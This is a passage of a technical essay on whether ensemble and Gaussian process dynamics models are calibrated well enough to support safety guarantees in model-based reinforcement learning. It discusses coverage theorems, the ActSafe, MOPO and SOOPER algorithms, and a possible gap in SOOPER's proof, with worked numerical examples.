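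High enough average coverage also guarantees coverage in a small region. If the region contains a share $q$ of the data and needs coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, average coverage of $1 - \alpha q$ is enough, because even if every miss falls in the region, the misses make up at most a share $\alpha$ of it. To guarantee 95% coverage beside the obstacle, the average would have to be 99.75% if that region held 5% of the data, and 99.95% if it held 1%. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method that guarantees coverage in every region of a given size can do much better than this. They also restate an older theorem that, with continuous inputs, any method that guarantees coverage at each individual input without assumptions must produce intervals of infinite expected length almost everywhere.

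Testing cannot show that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated at each input. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves that for any test such a forecaster sometimes passes, there is a data distribution under which it is badly calibrated at almost every input and passes at least as often. This is because a dataset with continuous inputs almost never contains the same input twice, and with one outcome per input, no test can distinguish random noise from a deterministic function that varies wildly.

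These theorems allow any environment, whereas safety proofs assume something about the dynamics, typically that they are smooth. Suppose engineers know that the model's error changes by at most 2 centimetres for every centimetre between two states. If the error is 1 centimetre at a tested state, it is at most 21 centimetres at a state 10 centimetres away. The guarantee depends on the figure of 2, which the engineers must know from somewhere other than the tests. It also requires tests at closely spaced states. If states and actions have ten dimensions in total, each running from 0 to 1, it takes $5^{10}$ tests, almost ten million, to get within 0.1 of every point along every dimension.

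Curi and colleagues write that neural networks "are not calibrated in general" but that recalibration, a correction fitted after training, can make them satisfy the well-calibrated condition. They cite a 2018 recalibration method, as do Wendl and colleagues. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) also relies on recalibrated one-step predictions. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, the 2018 method's definition of calibration averages over inputs and concerns outcomes rather than mean dynamics. I don't think recalibration of this kind can establish the condition without further assumptions about $f$. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) treats obtaining a theoretically well-calibrated dynamics model as an open problem, especially when the data distribution changes, and uses an ensemble as a heuristic substitute.

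### Coverage under the policy that the model helps choose

Average coverage also depends on which states it includes. In the obstacle example, 5% of the test transitions came from beside the obstacle. If the agent switches to a policy that spends 40% of its time there, coverage falls from 95% to 60% even though the model has not changed. Coverage on the training data can be even more misleading, because the networks have already fitted those outcomes. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) found that testing a walking robot's dynamics model on training episodes made no clear difference at one step but made the spread look better calibrated than it was at 100 steps.

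Average calibration can be enough for a limit on expected cost, but only if the average is taken over the states and actions that the agent's policy produces. Malik and colleagues prove that, in a discrete environment, a calibrated model gives the correct value of a policy, and the same mathematics applies to cost. But the agent must choose its policy before it has data from running that policy.

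Model exploitation makes this worse, because it draws the planner towards states where the model underestimates the cost. Zhao and colleagues simulated a similar process with a bank whose customers exploit errors in its credit forecasts. Forecasts that are calibrated only on average lose their guarantee when the mix of customers changes. The bank lost less money with forecasts trained to be calibrated at individual inputs, which adding randomness to each forecast made possible. The same method may not help a planner, which can query the model thousands of times and keep the most favourable forecast.

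The well-calibrated condition does not have this problem, because it covers every state and action, whichever policy the planner selects.

### One step and whole trajectories

The condition bounds only the one-step error, which Curi and colleagues point out is all their algorithm needs. From the current state, an algorithm can consider every next state within $\beta_n \sigma_n$ of the mean prediction, then repeat this from each of those states. If the one-step bound holds everywhere and we ignore noise, the trajectories it considers include the true one.

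The resulting range can be very wide. If the one-step error is at most 1 centimetre and the dynamics amplify errors by 10% per step, the bound on the position error after 25 steps is 98 centimetres.

One-step coverage that holds only on average does not extend to trajectories in this way. If every step independently has a 95% chance of falling inside its interval, only 28% of 25-step trajectories stay inside throughout. Recorded transitions may also omit states where the guarantee requires calibration. For example, Wendl and colleagues add up the spread along trajectories simulated with the mean model, so their bound is valid only if the condition holds at simulated states that the real car may never reach.

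A spread can be adequate for one step and still be far smaller than the error of a long prediction. Singh studied a model in which every ensemble member receives the ensemble's mean prediction as its next input. At step 100, the spread therefore measures the members' disagreement about that step alone, not the error accumulated over the previous 99. Singh argues that a growing gap between the two does not mean the spread fails as a one-step measure, but does rule out using it as a bound on error over the whole trajectory.

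### Ranking errors and sizing them

An ensemble's spread ranks errors correctly if it is larger wherever the error is larger. That can be enough to choose the more reliable of two predictions. A claim that expected cost is at most $d$ also requires the spread to be the right size, because that size determines the number compared with the fixed budget $d$.

Engineers can correct a spread that is too small by a constant factor if they know the factor. If the spread is a third of the right size everywhere, tripling $\beta$ restores the bound. In Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, the penalty weight $\lambda$ is proportional to $\beta$, so tripling $\lambda$ has the same effect.

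When the factor varies by state, $\beta$ has to match the largest ratio of error to spread. Here is an example with three regions:

| Region | Error | Spread | Ratio | Bound with $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 | 4 cm |
| Wet patch | 4 cm | 2 cm | 2 | 8 cm |
| Beside the obstacle | 12 cm | 3 cm | 4 | 12 cm |

The ranking is perfect, but if the engineers set $\beta$ to 1 because that fits the open track, the bound beside the obstacle is 3 centimetres while the error is 12 centimetres. Setting $\beta$ to 4 makes the bound valid everywhere but overstates the error on the open track by a factor of four. If the spread is zero where the error is not, as with the new tyres in the ensemble with weight decay, no value of $\beta$ is large enough.

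In Singh's tests, the factor also grew with the length of the prediction, and a constant penalty weight cannot correct for this growth.

### When the spread is too large

Overestimating the error keeps the bound valid, so a model can be well calibrated but useless. Wu and Gales describe a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of each class, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Malik and colleagues therefore want forecasts to be sharp, meaning as certain as possible, as well as calibrated.

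Suppose a car has a safety budget of 10 and a choice of two routes. The fast route has a predicted cost of 4 and a total spread of 2, and the slow route has a predicted cost of 1 and a total spread of 0.5. With a penalty weight of 2, the penalised costs are 8 and 2, so both routes are allowed. With a weight of 4, the fast route's penalised cost rises to 12, and only the slow route is allowed. With a weight of 20, even the slow route has a penalised cost of 11, so the car stays parked, which satisfies the constraint if parking has zero cost.

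*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) uses two adjustable factors to widen an ensemble's error bounds, and the set of states with a safety guarantee shrinks as these factors increase. In the experiments in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, the set of states that the algorithm could certify grew as the model's error and uncertainty fell.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that excessive pessimism can prevent an agent from collecting the evidence that would reduce its uncertainty. For example, an agent driving a car can't learn how the car handles on wet patches if it avoids them all. Wendl and colleagues avoid a complete standstill by assuming that the agent begins with a policy that meets the constraint in every model within the initial bounds. Wider bounds include more models, so such a policy becomes harder to find and may not exist.

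## Gaussian process confidence bounds and what ensembles lack

The well-calibrated condition is an assumption for an ensemble of neural networks, but for a Gaussian process it can be proved from more basic assumptions about the dynamics. Much of the theory of safe exploration therefore relies on Gaussian processes, even where the experiments use ensembles.

### The posterior mean and variance

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model over functions. Engineers choose a kernel $k(x,x')$, the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs, where $x$ stands for a state and an action together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

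$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for inputs several length scales $\ell$ apart.

Suppose the agent has recorded outcomes $y$ at $n$ inputs. For one dimension of the state and a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at a new input $x$ are

$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \nu^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \nu^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x).$$

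The matrix $K_n$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, the vector $k_n(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each recorded input, and $\nu^2$ is the noise variance assumed in the model.

The first term of the variance is its prior value $k(x,x)$, and the second is the reduction due to the data. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, so the prior variance is the same everywhere. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels are stationary and also fall to zero with distance. Far from the data, every entry of $k_n(x)$ is therefore close to zero, and the variance is close to its prior value. With a linear kernel, however, the modeled function is a straight line through the origin, so tests at one input reduce the variance at every other.

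Suppose a car's excess stopping distance depends on road temperature. Engineers choose a prior standard deviation of 1 metre and a length scale of 10 °C. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and all tests take place at 20 °C.

| Road temperature | Posterior standard deviation after 4 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.45 m | 0.10 m |
| 10 °C | 0.84 m | 0.80 m |
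| 0 °C | 0.99 m | 0.99 m |
| −10 °C | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |

More tests at 20 °C do not make the model overconfident about frost, whereas the members of a plain ensemble might all extrapolate the same way. But the variance formula does not include the outcomes $y$. The 1 metre at −10 °C comes from the engineers' prior and would still be 1 metre if ice added 12 metres to the true stopping distance.

### A bound at every input

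Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs $x$ and all $n$,

$$|\mu_n(x) - f(x)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(x), \qquad \beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

This is the well-calibrated condition for one dimension of the state, with an explicit formula for $\beta_n$.

The constant $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of $f$ in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions built from the kernel. The norm is large if the function takes large values or varies quickly compared with the kernel's length scale. The bound implies that $|f(x)| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$ for every $x$.

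Large noise values are assumed to be no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $R$. The information gain $\gamma_n$ is the most information that noisy measurements at any $n$ inputs could give about the function. It is larger for kernels that allow more varied functions. The failure probability $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm, so making it much smaller widens the bounds only slightly.

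The proof splits the error into two parts. The first arises because the formula pulls the posterior mean towards zero, so the mean would differ from $f$ even without noise. This part is at most $B\sigma_n(x)$. The second part comes from measurement noise and is at most $\sigma_n(x)$ times the second term of $\beta_n$.

The theorem treats $f$ as a fixed function rather than a random draw from the Gaussian process, and the probability is over the noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan describe the prior as only an aid to designing the algorithm. The guarantee therefore does not depend on whether the prior is right, but it does require a correct kernel and a correct $B$.

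With $B = 2$, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ in the temperature example, $\gamma_4$ is at most 1.39 after four tests, which gives $\beta_4 \approx 5.3$. This calculation uses $\nu^2 = 1$, although the theorem sets it slightly higher. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 raises $\beta_4$ only to 6.3, while doubling $B$ instead raises it to 7.3. With the original values, the older formula that Chowdhury and Gopalan improve on would give about 200.

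Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, tighten the bound by using the inputs that the agent actually recorded instead of the most informative ones possible. For $\nu^2$ up to 1, their formula is

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det(K_n + I) - 2\ln\delta}.$$

After 100 tests at 20 °C, the theorem gives $\beta_{100} \approx 5.3$ and limits the error at that temperature to about 0.5 metres. At −10 °C, the limit is 5.3 metres, but $B = 2$ already implies that the excess is at most 2 metres at any temperature. Far from the data, the theorem therefore adds nothing to the assumption about $B$, and the safety claim depends entirely on whether the engineers chose a large enough $B$.

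### Lyapunov functions and the pendulum

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as the ability to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. It uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which, like energy, is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If $v$ decreases at every step taken from a state where $v \le c$, a trajectory that starts in this set of states stays there and converges to the goal.

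The learned model predicts the next value of $v$ only approximately. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of change in the state, its next value is at most

$$v(\mu_n) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n.$$

At each state on a grid, the algorithm checks that this upper limit is below the current value by more than a margin that covers the gaps between grid points. Suppose $v$ is now 1.00, the predicted next value is 0.80, the allowance for model error is 0.10 and the grid margin is 0.05. The upper limit is $0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90$, which is below $1.00 - 0.05 = 0.95$, so the state passes. If the spread were twice as large, the allowance would be 0.20 and the upper limit would be 1.00, so the state would fail.

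The algorithm explores by trying the action with the widest confidence interval among those that keep the system inside the certified set. The new measurement narrows the interval, which may let the algorithm certify a larger set.

The theorem assumes a known Lyapunov function, known limits on how quickly the dynamics and the policy can change, a starting policy that is safe near the goal, and no random disturbance of the system itself. The exploration analysis also assumes the norm bound $B$. The experiment used a simulated pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular velocity, controlled by a single motor torque. The agent had a physics model with too low a mass and no friction, and the Gaussian process learned only that model's errors. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

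The pendulum has only two state variables, so the check can run on a grid. At 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 states, but a robot with twelve state variables would need $10^{24}$.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also found the theoretical $\beta_n$ too conservative and fixed it at 2. They acknowledge that the decrease in $v$ then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than jointly over all states. The theorem requires the joint guarantee, so it does not apply to the experiment.

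### Planning with ellipsoids

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) extend the one-step bound to whole plans. They want the system to satisfy its constraints, such as keeping a car in its lane, at every step of its operation with probability at least $1-\delta$.

From the current state, the algorithm computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state if the bound holds. It applies a simplified physics model, then widens the result by $\beta_n\sigma_n$ and by terms that account for the simplification error and the variation of the learned part within the ellipsoid. It repeats this for each later step, starting from the previous ellipsoid. The planner includes feedback corrections because the ellipsoids quickly become unreasonably large without them.

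The planner accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one lies inside a known safe region. The method assumes that a backup controller can keep the system in that region indefinitely. If the planner finds no acceptable plan at the next step, the system carries out the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup controller. So the system always has a safe way to continue, provided that the model's bound holds.

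Koller and colleagues tested the method on another simulated pendulum, starting with 25 measurements from the safe region. They compared plans of one to five steps by how much the agent learned about the dynamics. One-step plans could barely leave the safe region, and four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was too large for effective exploration. So even with two state variables, the requirement to contain the whole trajectory limited useful plans to a few steps. This experiment also used $\beta_n = 2$.

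### When the bound or the kernel is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues cite both pendulum papers as examples of the common practice of replacing $\beta_n$ with a constant. They point out that this loses every guarantee based on the theorem, and that nobody has a principled way to derive such a constant from a real system's properties. In their own simulations with 50 measurements, the rigorous value of $\beta$ rose from 4.2 to 5.0 as $\delta$ fell from 10% to 0.01%.

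Those values were more than sufficient. For each of 50 test functions, Fiedler and colleagues generated 10,000 datasets, and the true function stayed within the bound every time. A smaller constant might therefore often work, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that it can fail even when the kernel and norm are known. The paper examines SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes settings such as controller gains and tests only those that its Gaussian process predicts to be safe. On random functions, the common shortcuts for $\beta$ led to violations of both the error bound and the safety constraint.

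Even with a correct formula, the confidence bounds are guaranteed only if $B$ is a valid upper bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to derive such a bound from typical engineering knowledge, and cites experiments in which too small a bound caused significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this bound.

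Data alone cannot determine $B$ either. If ice adds 12 metres at −10 °C, the norm in the temperature example is at least 12, but any number of tests at 20 °C could give the same results as tests on a road that never freezes. With $B = 2$, the theorem would bound the error at −10 °C by 5.3 metres, although the actual error is about 12 metres.

Some recent algorithms try to estimate the norm from data anyway. *PACSBO* (2024) treats the norm as a local quantity, so the agent can explore less cautiously where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that the norm of a function fitted to the data underestimates the true norm, so it deliberately overestimates the norm and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Functions with arbitrarily large norms can fit the same data, so such a guarantee must rely on some other assumption that excludes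 them.

The kernel can also be wrong. The theorem assumes that engineers know it in advance, but in practice they usually fit its length scale to the data. Fiedler and colleagues show that for the squared exponential kernel, the bound stays valid if the length scale is too short but can fail if it is too long. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, 6 of the 50 functions violated a nominal 99% bound in more than 1% of the datasets, and 13 violated a 99.99% bound in more than 0.01%. These failures appeared with only one of the two methods used to generate random test functions.

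Fiedler and colleagues also derive a bound that allows for a limited error in the kernel. The resulting intervals contained the true function in every repetition, but they were about 95 units wide on average, at least ten times as wide as the ordinary ones.

### What the ensemble is missing

Both model classes therefore need assumptions that engineers cannot check from the data. The difference is in how much those assumptions prove.

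| Part of the bound | Gaussian process | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that $f$ may be | Functions built from a chosen kernel | No explicit description |
| Limit on size, $B$ | A stated number | None |
| Noise level, $R$ | A stated number | Each network learns a variance |
| Information gain | Computable from the recorded inputs for Fiedler and colleagues' version | No standard equivalent |
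| Spread, $\sigma_n$ | A formula in the recorded inputs | Depends on outcomes and random starts |
| Multiplier, $\beta_n$ | Follows from the other rows and $\delta$ | Engineers choose it or fit it to test data |

The noise level $R$ causes the least trouble, since engineers could assume the same value for either model. The lack of an equivalent to $B$ is the critical problem, because training an ensemble specifies neither a set of functions that contains the true dynamics nor a limit on their size.

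Even if the engineers knew that the dynamics had a norm of at most $B = 2$ under some kernel, they couldn't conclude that the ensemble's error is at most twice its spread. Such a bound holds for a Gaussian process because the same matrix determines both its mean and its variance. An ensemble's spread comes from differences between training runs, which have no such relationship to the error except in special cases, such as the modified infinitely wide networks of He and colleagues.

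A Gaussian process with positive prior variance also keeps a positive variance after any finite number of noisy measurements. Any bounded error is therefore within some finite multiple of the spread, even if the kernel is wrong and the multiple is unknown. The members of an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction, and then the spread is zero and no multiple of it covers the error.

Engineers use ensembles anyway because exact Gaussian processes do not scale. A run with 5 million transitions gives a matrix $K_n$ with 25 trillion entries, or about 200 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of $n$. Fiedler and colleagues note that the bound stays valid if the model uses only a subset of the data and keeps its kernel fixed, but the rest of the data then go unused.

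High input dimension can also keep the bound loose. For a commonly used Matérn kernel, the growth rate that Chowdhury and Gopalan quote for the information gain is roughly $n^{0.29}$ with one input dimension and $n^{0.96}$ with ten. Since $\beta_n$ grows with the square root of the information gain, $\beta_n$ could grow almost as fast as the spread can shrink in ten dimensions, so extra data might hardly tighten the bound.

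Images are even harder for Gaussian processes. Shifting a camera image by a few pixels can change thousands of pixel values, so a standard kernel could treat two views of the same scene as unrelated. Neural networks can learn which differences matter, which is a good reason to use them for prediction, but this does not give ensembles the kind of confidence bound that Gaussian processes have.

### ActSafe's theorem and experiments

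*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for Gaussian processes and uses an ensemble in its larger experiments. It requires the constraint on expected cost to hold in every learning episode, as Wendl and colleagues do.

The algorithm keeps a set of plausible models, those within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean prediction. It calculates a policy's cost under the worst of these models and permits the policy only if that cost is within budget. In the first phase, the agent chooses the permitted policy that leads through the states where the plausible models differ most. The resulting data rule out some of these models, so the worst-case cost falls and the algorithm can permit more policies. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward.

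The theorem assumes a known norm bound $B$ for the dynamics, Gaussian noise, limits on how quickly the dynamics and cost can change, and an initial set of safe policies. Under these conditions, all policies the agent runs satisfy the constraint with probability at least $1-\delta$. This follows because if the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the true cost can't exceed the worst-case cost. The same reasoning would work for any well-calibrated model.

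As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. It never violated the constraints during ten episodes of exploration on either task. A version that planned with the mean prediction alone did violate them, as did an exploration algorithm that ignored safety. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than the other two.

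This is good evidence that allowing for the spread helps, but the implementation departs from the theorem. Finding the worst plausible model is too hard, so the algorithm samples trajectories and uses the one with the highest cost. It draws a new random error at every step, so the errors partly cancel, as they do when PETS picks a random ensemble member at each step. A model error that stayed constant across steps could therefore produce a higher cost than any of the sampled trajectories.

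The larger experiments took camera images as input and used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must avoid hazards. The dynamics model was an ensemble of recurrent state space models, networks that compress images into an internal state and predict how that state changes. Training took 5 million steps, and the cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the three methods it was compared with, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three harder tasks with sparse rewards, it violated the constraint only once and earned far more reward than a version that did not seek out uncertain states. In another experiment, As and colleagues trained an agent in one simulated environment, then changed the motor gearing and floor friction. Without the allowance for spread and the constrained optimiser, the agent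 did not always adapt safely.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover any of these results with images. The theorem starts from policies that are already safe, but in the main experiments the agent collected data for 200,000 steps before safety counted. According to As and colleagues, a randomly initialised network cannot ensure safety without prior knowledge, and the early data could come from a supervised setting.

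As and colleagues define the set of plausible models as the ensemble members, so the proof would require one of a few trained networks to match the true dynamics exactly. In practice, their algorithm adds a spread penalty to the predicted cost, as Wendl and colleagues do. A large enough penalty weight $\lambda$ would make the penalised cost an upper bound on the true cost, but As and colleagues set $\lambda$ by hand.

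## How model spread becomes an upper bound on cost

If a model is well calibrated, adding a large enough multiple of its spread to the predicted cost of every step gives an upper bound on a policy's true expected cost. The proof also determines how large the multiple must be.

### From a one-step error to a total cost

A model error affects later costs because the agent ends up in a different state from the one the model predicted. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted cost that a policy $\pi$ incurs from state $s$ onwards in the real environment. Let $W_k$ be the expected discounted cost of a run in which the first $k$ transitions come from the mean model $\mu_n$ and all later ones from the real environment. When $k = 0$, every transition is real, so $W_0 = J_c(\pi, f)$. As $k$ grows, $W_k$ approaches the model's predicted cost, $J_c(\pi, \mu_n)$.

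The runs behind $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ differ only in how they generate the transition from $s_k$. Both continue in the real environment afterwards, so

$$W_k - W_{k+1} = \gamma^{k+1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(f(s_k,a_k)+\omega) - V(\mu_n(s_k,a_k)+\omega)\big].$$

Adding these differences for all $k$ cancels everything except the first and last terms:

$$J_c(\pi, f) = J_c(\pi, \mu_n) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_n}\big[V(f(s_t,a_t)+\omega) - V(\mu_n(s_t,a_t)+\omega)\big].$$

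The states $s_t$ here are the ones that the model visits, so an algorithm can simulate them. It can't compute $V$, which depends on the real environment, but an upper limit on each expected difference is enough. Write $\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ for the length of the vector of spreads across the state's dimensions. If each expected difference is at most $\kappa\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert$, then

$$J_c(\pi, f) \le \mathbb{E}_{\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \gamma\kappa.$$

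One way to find $\kappa$ relies on noise in the environment. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and $C$, so that $V$ is at most $C/(1-\gamma)$, and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_\omega$ in every dimension. The predicted and real next states then have distributions of the same shape, with centres separated by the model's error. Wendl and colleagues use the bound

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[V(f+\omega)] - \mathbb{E}[V(\mu_n+\omega)]\big| \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\, \min\left(\frac{\lVert f-\mu_n\rVert}{\sigma_\omega},\, 1\right).$$

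With an error of 1 centimetre and noise of 10 centimetres, the two distributions nearly coincide, and the expected later cost can differ by at most a tenth of its maximum. If the noise is also 1 centimetre, the bound allows a difference as large as the maximum. The bound weakens as noise decreases because a small error could then reliably put the car on the wrong side of a cliff edge. Calibration bounds the unknown error $\lVert f-\mu_n\rVert$ by a multiple of $\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$, which can then replace it.

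The other way assumes that $V$ is smooth. If $V$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance, then $\kappa = L_V\beta$, and this approach works without noise. But $L_V$ can be enormous when the dynamics amplify errors. The constant in an analysis by Curi and colleagues includes a smoothness constant of the dynamics raised to the power $N-1$ for an episode of $N$ steps. If errors grow by 10% per step, that factor is about 10 for 25 steps and about $10^{41}$ for 1,000 steps.

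### MOPO's penalty

The argument came to safe reinforcement learning from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot correct its model by collecting more data. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applied the argument to reward. The method subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward to get a lower bound on the true reward, then maximises that bound.

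Their condition on the penalty is that an error estimator $u$ be admissible, meaning that

$$D\big(\hat T(s,a),\, T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

where $\hat T$ and $T$ are the model's and the environment's distributions over the next state and $D$ is a distance between distributions. The penalised reward is $r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, and $\lambda$ depends on the choice of $D$. With total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, it is enough that rewards are bounded. With Wasserstein distance, which also takes account of how far apart the outcomes are, the value function must be smooth. Yu and colleagues prefer the first option because they consider smoothness generally impossible to verify in their setting.

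Bounded reward is a mild assumption, but it makes admissibility harder to achieve. In an environment without noise, two distributions with slightly different centres do not overlap, so an admissible $u$ would have to take its maximum value wherever the model was even slightly wrong.

If $u$ is admissible, the learned policy's true return is at least that of any other policy $\pi$, minus $2\lambda$ times the discounted sum of $u$ along $\pi$'s simulated trajectories. The factor is 2 because $\pi$'s simulated return may be lower than its true return by $\lambda$ times that sum, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again.

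The implementation sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the next state. These standard deviations are the networks' estimates of noise, so $u$ ignores disagreement between their mean predictions. If five networks all predict noise of 0.6 metres in a stopping distance, $u$ is 0.6 whether their means are within a centimetre of one another or 5 metres apart. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and let the user choose $\lambda$, with a larger value if $u$ underestimates the error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes later versions of MOPO that use other ensemble-based estimators, including the largest disagreement among members.

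MOPO earned a higher average score than the same kind of algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated robot movement. On the twelfth, a one-legged hopper with partly expert data, MOPO scored 23.7 and the algorithm without the penalty scored 56.0. These results show that the penalty usually helps, but they do not test whether the penalised return was a lower bound on the true return. A reliable bound matters more for cost than for reward, because its failure can lead to a constraint violation and not just a worse policy than expected.

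### When SOOPER hands over control

Wendl and colleagues apply the bound to cost in an algorithm called SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). One policy explores to find reward, and a cautious fallback policy, which they call a policy prior, takes over when continuing would be too risky. The fallback policy comes from a simulator or existing data.

Like ActSafe, SOOPER keeps a set of plausible models. The pessimistic cost value of a state is the fallback policy's expected cost from there under the worst of these models. SOOPER computes an upper bound on it with the mean model and a spread penalty:

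$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big],$$

where every action after the first comes from the fallback policy.

At step $t$, the exploring policy proposes an action $a_t$. The agent executes it only if

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The first term is the cost the agent has already incurred, and the second is the bound on the cost that would follow if it took this one action and then handed control to the fallback policy. Suppose the budget is 25, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has incurred a discounted cost of 12 after 50 steps. $\gamma^{50}$ is about 0.61. An action with $Q = 15$ gives a total of 21.1, so the agent takes it. An action with $Q = 25$ gives 27.1, so the fallback policy takes over and, according to the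 proof, keeps control until the end of the episode.

The check requires the model to be accurate only about one more exploring action and the fallback policy's behaviour after it, because it doesn't predict the cost of continuing with the exploring policy.

The agent trains its exploring policy inside the model. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would trigger a handover, with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would still earn. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more on its own. It also receives a reward bonus proportional to the spread. *SOMBRL* (2025) uses the same approach for exploration without safety constraints. If the ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction in some region, the small spread makes the cost penalty there too low and gives the agent no bonus for collecting the data that would expose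 the error.

### Theorem 1 and a problem with luck

Theorem 1 of Wendl and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER meets the constraint on expected cost in every learning episode. It assumes a well-calibrated model, Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics and costs, a known norm bound under a kernel, and a safe fallback policy. The penalty weight is

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma_\omega},$$

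where $d_S$ is the number of state dimensions and $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's maximum value.

The proof appears to have a gap unrelated to ensembles. It bounds the cost separately for the case where the fallback policy takes over after a step and the case where it does not, as if every random outcome of that step led to the same case. But the agent may hand over control after a bad outcome and continue exploring after a good one.

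Here is an example with a perfect model, a budget of 10 and no discounting. Handing over to the fallback policy immediately would cost 1. The exploring policy instead proposes a zero-cost action, after which a gust of wind puts the car on the dry or the wet side of the road with equal probability. Handing over would then cost 2 on the dry side and 17 on the wet side, an average of 9.5, so the check allows the action. On the dry side, the exploring policy then proposes an action that costs 9, with no cost afterwards, and the check allows it because 9 is below 10. On the wet side, the fallback policy takes over and incurs a cost of 17. The average cost is 13, which exceeds the budget.

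When good luck keeps the cost low, the agent uses up the leftover budget, which it needed to offset the higher cost of bad luck. With a perfect model, the cost exceeds the budget by at most the amount that one random outcome can add to the cost of handing over. That amount may be small for a car with little noise per step.

One possible repair gives the agent a fixed budget for exploration. Each exploring action reduces the budget by the amount it raises expected cost above that of an immediate handover, and these reductions are never reversed. In the example, the budget starts at 9. The first action raises the expected cost from 1 to 9.5, which uses 8.5 and leaves 0.5. On the dry side, the next action would raise it from 2 to 9. That increase of 7 exceeds the remaining budget, so the agent hands over. The average cost is then 9.5. With a learned model, the agent would need upper bounds on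 these increases as well.

Theorem 2 bounds the total reward that SOOPER loses over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, by a multiple of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ is the information gain. The average loss per episode is guaranteed to approach zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Chowdhury and Gopalan quote a faster growth rate than this for the common Matérn kernel, even with one input dimension.

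### How large the weight is

Take a maximum cost of 1 per step, $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, 17 state dimensions, $\beta = 2$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The weight is

$$\lambda = 1 \times 99 \times \frac{(1+\sqrt{17}) \times 2}{0.1} \approx 10{,}100.$$

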